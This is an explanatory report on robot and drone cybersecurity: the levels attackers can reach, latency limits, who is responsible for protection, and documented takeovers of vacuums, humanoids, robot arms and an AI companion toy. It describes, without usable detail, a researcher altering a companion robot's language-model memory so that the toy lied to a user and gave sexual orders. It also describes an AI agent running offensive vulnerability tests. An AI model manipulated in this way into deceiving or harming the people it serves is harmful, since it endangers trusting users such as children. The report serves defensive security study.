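# Cybersecurity of robots and drones: which levels to protect, who is responsible, and what protection costs in performance

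## How a robot works, where it can be attacked and who looks after it

Robot cybersecurity is the practice of protecting robots from people who want to mislead them, take them over or stop them from working. Engineers call a robot a cyber-physical system because its software reads sensors and drives physical parts. Factory arms, delivery drones, four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and driverless cars all fit this description. On these machines, unlike on an office computer, an intruder who changes a number in memory may also change where a heavy object goes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) gives the example of a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second. It carries about 225 joules, as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres, which is enough to injure someone severely.

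### The control loop

A drone delivering a parcel stays in the air by repeating a cycle called the control loop: it senses, estimates, decides and acts. The names for the parts used here come from the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot. The sensors include an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that senses acceleration and rotation, which most PX4 drivers read 1,000 times a second. A drone usually also has a receiver for satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system), and often a camera or a LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An estimator combines these readings into a best guess of where the drone is and how it is tilted. A controller compares this guess with a setpoint, the state the drone should be in, and computes a correction. A mixer then translates the correction into a command for each motor.

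PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows how the software of a drone with several rotors controls flight in stages, each taking its goal from the one before. The software calculates a desired velocity from the error in position, then a desired acceleration from the error in velocity, and converts that acceleration into a tilt and a thrust. The tilt sets a rate of rotation, which sets the commands to the motors. If the position used in the first stage is false, the drone will fly to the wrong place even if every stage works correctly.

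The stages run at very different speeds. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 to 500 cycles a second (2 to 5 milliseconds each) for the inner loop that keeps a drone level, and 50 to 100 (10 to 20 milliseconds each) for the outer loop that navigates. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2022) puts the fastest inner loops at 1,000 cycles a second, or one millisecond each, on a small dedicated processor. On the palm-sized drones that *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) covers, a neural network that looks for obstacles takes 55 to 160 milliseconds per picture, so the drone has to steady itself 30 to 80 times between one picture and the next. The vision software therefore passes setpoints down to the faster loop and never drives the motors directly.

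The fast loop has little time to spare. At 250 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, and Giacomossi and colleagues warn that a delay of more than about half a millisecond can destabilise the drone. They ran such a loop for a simulated flight on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while other programs kept the processor busy. With ordinary Linux scheduling, the loop sometimes started more than 9 milliseconds late, a delay of over two cycles. A real-time version of Linux that gave the loop priority kept the worst delay under 0.225 milliseconds. Any security software on the same processor has to fit into the time that remains.

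Signals that leave the drone take longer than those that stay on board. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) controlled a drone over mobile networks and measured the time from sending each command at the ground station to receiving confirmation. The average was 98 milliseconds over a commercial 5G network in Türkiye, where about one command in twenty took 150 milliseconds or more, and 67.5 milliseconds over the researchers' own 5G network in Norway. The two trials differed in too many ways to show that private networks are inherently faster, but both indicate the rough size of the delay.

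A cloud service that interprets images adds computing time to the network delay. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of driverless cars, reports a computing time of about 58 milliseconds for a model that interprets images and text, and 145 for one that also outputs driving actions. With the network delay included, a cloud exchange takes a couple of hundred milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 3 metres. Small added delays matter too. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a robot whose AI model ran on a separate computer completed 80% of its tasks over an ideal connection, but 70% with an average delay of 10 milliseconds added each way. The delay between sending a message or taking a reading and being able to act on it is called latency, and it is the main way security measures reduce a robot's performance.

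### The levels an attacker can reach

An attacker can enter this loop at several levels.

| Level | Its job in the delivery drone | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Report the drone's motion, position and surroundings | Feed a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real (spoofing), or drown the true signal (jamming) |
| Control software and AI models | Estimate, decide and command the motors | Alter the program or its settings, or present an image or instruction that leads an AI model to a harmful decision |
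| Onboard network | Carries messages between sensors, computers and motors, in many robots through the open-source framework ROS 2 | Read the messages, or insert false ones |
| Radio links | Connect the drone to its operator by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile network or dedicated radio | Listen in, block commands, or send commands in the operator's place |
| Cloud service | Assigns deliveries, stores maps and video | Watch through the cameras, or give orders to every drone on the account |
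| Updates and suppliers | Bring in new software and parts | Plant harmful code before the drone reaches its owner, or in a later update |

Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robots and sorted 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from the mechanical body up to conversation with people. Sabouri lists six kinds of attack on four-legged robots, one of which involves the operator's virtual-reality headset. Surve and colleagues found that problems concentrate at the interfaces, where one part of the robot accepts data from another. Sabouri also notes that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. For example, a password on a drone's radio link does not protect the onboard network behind it if that network acts on any message it receives.

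An attacker does not always need the radio. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) complain in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* that robots too often have exposed network and USB ports, which is a particular problem for machines that travel alone through unsupervised places. A delivery drone that lands in strangers' gardens lacks the locked door that protects an office server. Co-author Víctor Mayoral Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security.

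Attacks also differ in how many machines they reach. Someone who spoofs a GNSS signal or plugs a cable into a port has to be near the target, and affects that drone and perhaps a few others in range. Someone who controls the cloud service or the update server can reach the whole fleet from another continent. If robots share credentials, an attack that starts nearby can also spread through the fleet. According to Sabouri, Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots its own cryptographic keys, while robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree have had credentials in common across the fleet, and researchers have shown an exploit that can spread from one robot to the next over Bluetooth. Bluetooth has a short range, but each infected robot can pass the attack on, so it can reach robots far from the original attacker.

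### Integrity, availability and safety

Security engineers judge damage by three properties of information, which OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* (2024) defines using wording from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or disclose the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it, and that its apparent source is its real one. Availability means that people and systems can access it reliably and on time. For the drone, confidentiality covers the video of the gardens it passes, integrity covers the position estimate and the commands, and availability covers the loop meeting its deadlines.

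Security priorities change when a computer controls something that moves. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) contrasts computers that control physical processes with office systems. In an office, the confidentiality and integrity of data come first, some delay is acceptable, and rebooting is a normal response to trouble. In a physical process, human safety comes first, and delay or even a moment of downtime may be unacceptable. If a drone's control loop runs 250 times a second, a one-second freeze makes it miss 250 corrections. Sabouri argues that a delay of 50 milliseconds, which would not affect a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase and fall. Integrity matters because the motors act on whatever data they receive, so the University of York's *cobots threat modelling*, a guide to robot arms that work beside people, lists physical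 safety under integrity. Confidentiality still matters for a robot with cameras in somebody's home, and also because an attacker with a stolen password can soon tamper with a robot's data or commands.

Safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with adversaries, are separate disciplines that calculate risk differently. According to *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020), safety engineers multiply the likelihood of an event by its severity, while security engineers have to consider who poses a threat, what access they have, and what the loss would be. Likelihood is harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents. Engineers can measure how fast a bearing wears out, but an attacker chooses when to act and can make two components fail together that would almost never do so by chance.

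Safety and security usually have the same goal, since a security flaw can make a robot unsafe. Zhu and colleagues describe how an intruder on the Wi-Fi of a factory transport robot could reprogram its safety controller so that the robot no longer stopped for people. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

Safety and security conflict over the emergency stop. For safety, anyone should be able to trigger it at once, without a password, but that also means anyone can use it for sabotage. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), which describes experimental attacks on a remotely operated surgical robot called Raven II, concludes that someone who knows the system could easily abuse the emergency stop to make the robot unusable, a serious problem during surgery. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) raises the same concern about stops that exist only in software, because an intruder who is already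 inside could use them to halt the whole system.

Stopping is not always safe, either. A drone that cuts its motors in the air falls on whatever is below, and a humanoid that loses power collapses. In the design that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes, the humanoid must therefore come to rest standing in balance, and it stays still until an operator resets it by hand. This is sound safety practice, but it means that a saboteur who triggers the stop once can halt the work until somebody arrives to reset the robot. A reasonable compromise is to let everyone within reach use the physical stop button, but require proof of identity from anyone who sends a stop over a network. Where safety and security cannot be reconciled, NIST gives priority to safety: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

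### Who looks after the machine

No single party controls all the levels. In Plant Engineering's *Cybersecurity required for safe IIoT robots*, Nigel Stanley of the testing and certification firm TÜV Rheinland divides the work of securing a robot among the manufacturer, the integrator and the operator.

The manufacturer designs the robot, writes its built-in software and issues the updates, so it is often the only party that can repair a flaw in the control software. It can also force customers to replace the default password at first use. But it cannot foresee every use. Nathaniel Cole, a security tester quoted in the same article, points out that manufacturers want customers to attach their own tools and invent their own applications, which makes security hard to build in.

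Component suppliers provide the manufacturer with parts such as the GNSS receiver, the motor controller or a software library. A supplier can fix its own part but has no say in how the manufacturer connects it. The safety controller in that factory transport robot still had its default password when the robot went into use. Stanley adds that attackers trying to enter a well-defended plant may find its smaller suppliers an easier target.

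The integrator installs the robot for a particular task. It chooses the network connections, the accessories and many of the settings, but generally has to accept the manufacturer's software as supplied. The operator runs the robot and controls the passwords, the surrounding network and the timing of updates. These controls matter a good deal. Design Engineering reports the argument that a robot arm gives an intruder little help in reaching other systems if the plant segments its network, restricts data flow and keeps unneeded services turned off.

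An operator cannot write a missing patch, though. NIST notes that support for such equipment sometimes comes from a single vendor, and that a customer who installs outside security software without the vendor's approval can lose that support. Even a finished update has to be tested, and the owner has to schedule a stoppage days or weeks ahead to install it. The equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office computers.

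The owner may be the operator or a leasing company that never sees the robot. Owners decide what to buy, what to spend on upkeep and when to scrap the machine, but they depend on others for the technical work. Part of the drone's loop belongs to companies outside this list. In the Turkish flights, Mehmood and colleagues could see that a command was late but not why, because only the mobile network company controlled the radio settings and routing. A bystander, such as someone in the garden where the drone comes down, can change nothing at any level and may not know who operates the drone.

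These parties use the same terms for flaws. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat could exploit or trigger. A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in a common list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (NIST glossary, *common vulnerabilities and exposures*). The severity score (CVSS) rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and current versions class scores of 9.0 and above as critical.

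NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) "is not a measure of risk". This matters for robots because the same flaw can get the same basic score in an arm behind a fence and in a robot on a crowded pavement. CVSS version 4.0 added ratings for physical safety, as SecurityWeek reported, but they are in the optional parts of the score, and NIST's public database fills in only the basic part.

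When a drone has a millisecond to spare, six levels to defend and half a dozen parties who each control part of it, three practical questions arise. Which levels most need protection? Who among the designers, operators and owners should protect them? How much latency will protection add, how much energy will it use and how much functionality will be lost?

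## Case reports: robots on sale that researchers took over

Researchers can learn which levels of a robot need protection by buying one and trying to take it over. They have done this with vacuum cleaners, factory arms, a humanoid and a powered exoskeleton, and they usually report which protections were missing, what they could then control and how the manufacturer responded. A success proves that the attack works on that product, but it doesn't show how many other products would have resisted it.

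### Two early demonstrations

The factory transport robot whose default password let an intruder switch off its safety function came from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory, *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, covers robots shipped before June 2020. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* describes a test in which the company drove a robot of more than 70 kg towards an object at 1.5 metres per second with its safety function off. The robot's kinetic energy was about 79 joules, roughly a third of that of the running four-legged robot in Sabouri's example. Navigation still worked normally, so a bystander would have noticed nothing wrong until something got in the robot's way.

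By its own account, Alias Robotics forced MiR to react within a short time. A better factory password protects only new robots, and somebody still has to change the password on old ones. MiR's *PSA-007*, a notice last revised in September 2025, lists all software versions as affected, which suggests that a software update alone does not remove an old password.

The other early case involved ransomware, malicious software that locks a system until the owner pays. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) describes Akerbeltz, an example built to change manufacturers' attitude to security. Its developers withheld the code and the details of how it worked because they feared misuse. This was responsible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well Akerbeltz would have worked in a real factory. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) call it the first documented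 ransomware for industrial robots and name arms from Universal Robots as its target. Mayoral-Vilches and Ayucar-Carbajo also worked on Akerbeltz.

### Vacuum cleaners and toys that trusted the wrong account

In several newer cases, the attacker could be on another continent. In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reported that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials gave him access to their live camera feeds, microphones and maps. Azdoufal told the news site The Verge, which alerted DJI. The company fixed the flaw within weeks and later paid him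 $30,000.

Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes a similar fault in Shark vacuums, found by a researcher who uses the name tokay0. Each vacuum carried a certificate, a digital identity card that the cloud used to verify which machine was connecting. But SharkNinja, the manufacturer, had not limited what the holder of a certificate could do, so a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. In Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026), the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls this a failure of authorisation as opposed to authentication. The cloud verified the identity of the machine sending a command but did not check whether that machine was allowed to send it.

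The researcher tried the attack only on vacuums he had bought, and watched through the camera of one. He also monitored one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816 replied to a harmless probe, which gives an estimate of how many vacuums had the vulnerable feature. He did not take control of these devices, and Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had attacked customers.

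By his account, he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March. In early July the company promised to finish the repair by the 10th, then missed that date. He published his findings later that month. SharkNinja made the repair on 20 July and told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability." The repair took 20 weeks, even though the company only had to narrow the permissions in its own cloud account, which did not require owners to install anything.

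Azdoufal also examined Eiliko, a talking companion robot from Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's investigation with him. He could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. To test this, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

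Azdoufal then changed the robot's memory remotely. It told the reporter that both parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. Some of the language model's safeguards still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal altered only the reporter's robot but said an attacker could have changed the whole fleet at once. A toy like this is unlikely to injure anyone by moving, but a stranger who controls its speech can manipulate a child who trusts it. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings.

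### Unitree's humanoid

Unitree, whose robots shared credentials across the fleet, has the longest public record of disclosures. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (September 2025), Mayoral-Vilches found sophisticated defences alongside critical flaws in the company's G1 humanoid. That month, other researchers published the Bluetooth exploit that could spread between robots. PC Gamer reported their complaint that Unitree "showed no meaningful engagement". Unitree responded after the publicity, and IEEE RAS added a statement from the company to *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) on 29 September.

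Some researchers still distrusted Unitree after the incident. AHA!, a group that assigns CVE numbers, published a flaw in the protection of Unitree's update files (*CVE-2026-1442*, 2026) without telling the company first, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. By then, Laflamme was having a much better experience with Unitree. His *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes two ways that he and a colleague found to take over the company's four-legged Go2. They wrote to Unitree on 29 October 2025 and had a reply the next day. Unitree opened a security response centre in November and released a patch in February 2026. Laflamme praised the staff, although somebody had passed his confidential report to an outside researcher, who posted it online. Unitree also indicated that it would probably leave one of the flaws in the education version because of what that version has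 to allow.

Olivier Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, the education model of the humanoid. Anyone within Bluetooth range could request an encrypted package containing the robot's key. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the package, but it did so for any logged-in Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and further flaws in the robot's own software to gain full control of the computer that runs its movement.

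*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do with this control, including spying through the cameras and microphones, tampering with the movement software and disabling collision detection on a machine of about 40 kg. A hijacked robot could also attack another robot in range. Laflamme tried this with two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far the attack would spread across a warehouse or campus.

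Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him $5,000. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the check stops the attack as he demonstrated it, but does not stop someone who already has a robot's key. The remaining flaws were in the robot's firmware, up to version 1.5.2 according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), and needed a software update. When Laflamme published on 27 August, owners had no confirmed fix to install. He later said that Unitree released a new version on 1 September, which he had not tested, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

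### A four-legged robot without a login, and a factory arm

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has published two sets of flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics builds for difficult terrain. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) describes the main problem as a control link with no encryption or authentication, which let an outsider pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. The robot's network ports also accepted any device plugged into them, and ROS 2 ran behind them without authentication.

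Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reported three flaws in a version of the robot's app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Both advisories state, "No solution has been reported at this time." Ghost Robotics may have made repairs without telling INCIBE, but the advisories list no update to install, so an owner relying on them can only guard the ports and restrict who joins the network.

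Universal Robots' advisory *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a flaw in the Danish firm's factory arms. An optional network service on the controller passed incoming text to the operating system without filtering it properly, so anyone who could reach the service could run commands on the controller. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and a fix was ready the day the advisory was published. Universal Robots noted that an attack requires the service to be switched on and reachable, and that its arms are not designed to be directly accessible from the internet.

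In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, is less reassured by this. She says factory networks are often flat, with no internal barriers, so an intruder may have little trouble getting a foothold from which to reach the arms. She considers control of one arm the least severe outcome, since the attack could extend to a whole fleet and its attached equipment.

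The repair depends on the operator as well as the manufacturer, because each operator has to install the new version. An operator who must wait for a scheduled stoppage can meanwhile put the arm behind a firewall, limit which computers may connect, or turn the service off. A factory that does not use the service loses no functionality by turning it off.

### An AI agent examines a mower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

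In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published tests in which an AI agent, CAI, did much of the search for vulnerabilities. Alias Robotics developed CAI, so the company was evaluating its own tool. The researchers gave CAI only the name of each product. It looked for the robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, developed working attacks. A human operator guided the process and stepped in for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud. The paper's summary describes the discoveries as made "in an automated manner", which overstates the agent's independence.

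The Hookii Neomow, a robotic lawnmower, had a maintenance service that gave anyone on the local network full control without a login. The agent found credentials for Hookii's message server on the mower, and every mower in the fleet used the same ones. The server also still had its default administrator password. The agent used this access to list 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. Owners could do little about this because each mower had its own mobile data connection, which bypassed any protection on the home network, and the researchers found no documented way to turn it off. The mower also sent its position unencrypted every 30 seconds.

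The Hypershell X is a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. It accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication, and the researchers counted 177 commands in its app's code, some of which control the motors. It also accepted software updates without a digital signature proving they came from the manufacturer. Separately, leaked credentials gave access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails. From the code, the researchers suspected that a certain input might reverse the motors, which could endanger the wearer, but they did not confirm this with a working attack.

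The third product, the HOBOT S7 Pro, cleans windows while suction holds it to the glass. The agent got 16 kinds of command, including motor control, to work over Bluetooth without authentication. The researchers conclude that an attacker up to about 70 metres away could switch off the suction while the robot was on a window. They took the distance from the radio module's data sheet and do not report making a robot fall.

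The researchers counted 38 flaws in three products and rated 30 of them critical or high. A stricter count would come to about 31, which is still a lot. It would leave out two complaints about data protection, two exoskeleton flaws that the researchers found by reading code and never exploited, a data leak that they saw once and could not reproduce, and a debugging port that they assumed was open because that is the chip's usual setting. It would also merge two of the mower's nine entries, which concern the same unencrypted connection.

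The speed comparison is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the agent took about seven hours and estimate that experts needed 33 for the same robots. They state that the assessment times are not controlled measurements, and the agent's hours cover only the time it took to validate most of the flaws. A separate team of people examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also claim that finding these flaws would once have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 33 hours.

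The broader argument is that AI has removed the need for expertise, which used to protect robots. Azdoufal's experience with his vacuum cleaner supports this, since he was not looking for flaws and an AI assistant did much of the technical work, though he is a software engineer. However, the three products were easy targets, and the researchers themselves say the flaws did not require sophisticated attacks. Laflamme's three months on the G1 show that a better-defended robot can take much more work, and the study did not test the agent on one. The study is good evidence that an agent can quickly find missing logins and shared passwords, which is already a serious problem because so many robots have these flaws.

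The researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports", and the paper reports no fixes from any of the three. The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers, arguing that the system does little to get products repaired. Any count based on CVE numbers therefore omits these flaws.

### Where the failures were and who could repair them

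| Robot | Level that failed | Who could repair it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | Cloud service | Manufacturer | Repaired within weeks |
| Shark vacuums | Cloud service | Manufacturer | Repaired after 20 weeks |
| Energize Lab Eiliko | Cloud service | Manufacturer | Company would not answer questions |
| Hookii mower | Control software, cloud service | Manufacturer | No repair recorded |
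| Unitree G1 EDU | Radio link, cloud service, control software | Manufacturer; owner installs the firmware | Cloud repaired in about two months; later firmware not tested by the finder |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | Radio link, updates, cloud service | Manufacturer | Company declined reports |
| HOBOT window cleaner | Radio link, updates | Manufacturer | No repair recorded |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Radio link, onboard network | Manufacturer; operator can restrict access | No fix reported in either advisory |
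| Universal Robots arms | Control software | Manufacturer; operator installs the update | Fix released with the advisory |
| MiR transport robot | Control software (safety controller) | Manufacturer for new robots; integrator or operator for old ones | Default password ended with robots shipped from June 2020 |

In every row, some part of the system accepted commands without properly checking who sent them or whether the sender was authorized. The manufacturer could have added the missing check before the sale, and for most of the home robots nobody else could have. The owner of a Shark vacuum, for example, could only have taken it offline.

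Some of these checks would have very little effect on performance. A cloud service can verify that an account owns a robot when the two are first linked, which adds no latency to the control loop. Authenticating every command on the Vision 60's control link could add latency, because the check has to run each time the operator moves the robot.

No case in the table began with a false signal to a sensor. This may reflect the researchers' expertise more than the robots' weaknesses, since people who know networks and apps look for flaws there. The researchers also chose which robots to test instead of sampling the market at random. Laflamme and his colleague, for example, pooled their own money to buy a Go2. A researcher who spends months on a robot and fails to get in has little to publish, so the public hears about failures of security far more often than successes.

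The cases also come from a small group of researchers. Azdoufal found both the DJI and the Energize Lab flaws. Mayoral-Vilches worked on Akerbeltz, the 2025 study of the G1 and the tests with the AI agent, and Laflamme is a co-author of those tests. The ten cases in the table therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent samples, and the share that manufacturers repaired is weak evidence about the industry.

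These demonstrations do not show that criminals have attacked the robots. Universal Robots knew of no public exploitation of its flaw, and INCIBE lists none for the Vision 60. This is only mildly reassuring, because most owners would not notice a stranger watching through their vacuum cleaner's camera. The most suspicious trace in any of these reports was on Hookii's server, where an outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not identify its user, who may have been an intruder or someone working for the company.

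## Databases, network scans, interference records and surveys

To find out how common such weaknesses are among robots in general, people have compiled databases of published flaws, scanned the internet for exposed machines, logged interference with satellite navigation and sent out questionnaires. All these counts miss large groups of robots, and most of the figures depend heavily on where people chose to look.

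### Databases of known flaws

The newest count comes from an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched it on 2 December 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the first results, which use data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require a foothold on the machine, such as a user account, because that is the only other kind of access in the CVSS scoring system.

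Only 255 of these records (22%) are specific to robots, so the 79% figure mainly describes other products. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255, or about two-thirds, over a network without logging in and without the user doing anything. This fits the case reports, in which many robots accepted commands from strangers. The group also judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has proved such attacks.

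The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records (50%), against 90% for AI software. Some of this gap probably reflects a real difference in repairs, since a factory has to stop a robot to update it, while a programmer can replace a software library in minutes. But some robot flaws without a confirmed fix may also have been repaired. Developers of open-source AI software usually fix it in public, whereas a robot manufacturer can repair its cloud service without telling anyone. Even a published update can lack confirmation, as Unitree's September firmware for the G1 does. The safest reading is that manufacturers have fixed at least about half of the recorded robot flaws.

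The news report gives these totals without explaining how the group chose its records or what it accepted as evidence of a fix. These omissions matter because the group has close ties to VicOne, a company that sells robot security and helped to build the database. According to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, a page on a site that lists hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the community's hacking village. LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* indicates that the lab also assigns CVE numbers to flaws in robots. The same people can therefore look for flaws, number them and count them. The figures may still be right, but VicOne benefits from a large total, and its choice of products to examine affects what the database contains.

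The number of flaws in a database depends heavily on what it accepts. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued that general databases give robots sparse and biased coverage, and offered a specialised one. It held more than 280 flaws when Alias Robotics announced it in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, more than the 255 robot-specific records in the 2026 database, although researchers have published many new flaws since. The older database also accepted "weaknesses", which could include programming mistakes that nobody had shown how to exploit, so comparing the two totals wouldn't show whether robots have become safer.

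A database's contents also depend on what a few researchers choose to study. Alias Robotics' *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that the company issued more than 30 CVE numbers for robots and their parts in roughly its first sixteen months of assigning them, and that most of the flaws came from its own research. The 38 unnumbered flaws in the mower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner would equal 15% of the new database's robot records, so one team's decision about whether to seek CVE numbers can noticeably change the total.

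Repair times are hard to measure. In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) used the older database to compare three manufacturers. ABB, a large maker of industrial robots, fixed one flaw within 14 days of disclosure but took about 1,500 days (more than four years) on average. MiR and Universal Robots had flaws that were still open after more than a year. Only manufacturers that repair flaws have an average repair time, so ABB's long average doesn't necessarily mean it does worse than the other two. Mayoral-Vilches takes ABB's record as a sign of more security activity. The data are several years old, and Universal Robots has since released at least one fix together with its advisory.

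Mayoral-Vilches also compares public flaws with those in private databases. About four in five of the known flaws in ABB products were public, compared with about one in five of those in MiR and Universal Robots products. He treats this ratio as a measure of how ready a manufacturer is. The measure is doubtful because the researchers who find a flaw also help decide whether it becomes public, and some of those researchers here worked for his own company.

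All these databases omit robots that nobody has examined, so they don't distinguish those robots from ones that researchers examined and found secure. The databases also give each flaw one entry regardless of how many machines have it, so a fault in 68,000 talking toys counts as much as a fault in a laboratory arm that sold only twelve units.

### Scanning the internet for robots

A network scan can show whether strangers could reach robots that are in use. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) searched about 3.7 billion public internet addresses for the original Robot Operating System (ROS), the predecessor of ROS 2. The designers of the original ROS deliberately left out security because they had no clear model of the threats. Its central program treats any program that connects to it as trusted, so an exposed ROS system is roughly equivalent to a robot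 with no password.

The researchers looked for addresses that accepted a connection where ROS normally listens, discarded those that seemed to accept connections of any kind, checked that the rest replied in the form ROS would use, and then asked for the names of the system's data channels. They did not read the data or send any movement commands. They classed a system as a robot if the names indicated at least one sensor and at least one moving part, and did not indicate a simulator.

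Three scans between December 2017 and January 2018 found 144, 122 and 102 ROS systems in 28 countries. Of these, 19, 13 and 12 looked like robots. Around half of the systems in each scan were simulations or empty installations. DeMarinis and colleagues did not add the counts together, because many systems appeared in more than one scan. Many robots were online for only a few hours or days at a time, so a single scan would miss most of the robots exposed at some point in the year.

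The machines included wheeled research robots, Baxter factory-style arms, drones and the research version of a surgical robot. Two of them belonged to the researchers' own laboratory, which had not meant to put either online. To check that an exposed robot could be controlled, the team got permission from a research group at a US university, then viewed its robot's camera images and moved it over the internet. The scans alone could not show this, because they relied on channel names, and a channel can be called "gripper" when no gripper is attached.

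More than 70% of the systems were on university or research networks, where ROS was mostly used at the time. The method could find only robots that ran ROS with its usual settings, had a public address and were switched on that week. Home robots generally sit behind a router that hides them from such scans. Many also contact a cloud service themselves, so an attacker who controls the cloud account does not need to find their address. The largest scan found 19 likely robots, whereas hundreds of thousands of Shark vacuums replied in one cloud region. A robot's absence from an internet scan is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

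*Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) describes two further worldwide searches for ROS, made with a tool that could scan the whole internet in under five minutes. DeMarinis and colleagues had spread each of their scans over seven weekdays to avoid burdening other people's networks, a precaution an attacker might not take. They also set up a computer to record anyone else searching for ROS systems, and it logged only their own scan. They acknowledge that one such computer over one winter provides little evidence.

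ROS 2 replaced the central program with a messaging layer, usually one that follows the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard, in which programs find each other by exchanging discovery messages. DDS was designed for local networks. In a project that Mayoral-Vilches describes, researchers sent discovery messages across the internet and kept only valid replies, filtering out decoy computers that echo whatever they receive. They expected to find a couple of systems exposed by mistake and found several hundred. Thirty-five of these kept replying endlessly to a single message. The flaws that the project reported have CVE numbers from 2021, so the work dates from about then. Other industries use DDS too, so these were not hundreds of robots, but the result shows that people kept exposing such systems despite the earlier warning from the experience with ROS.

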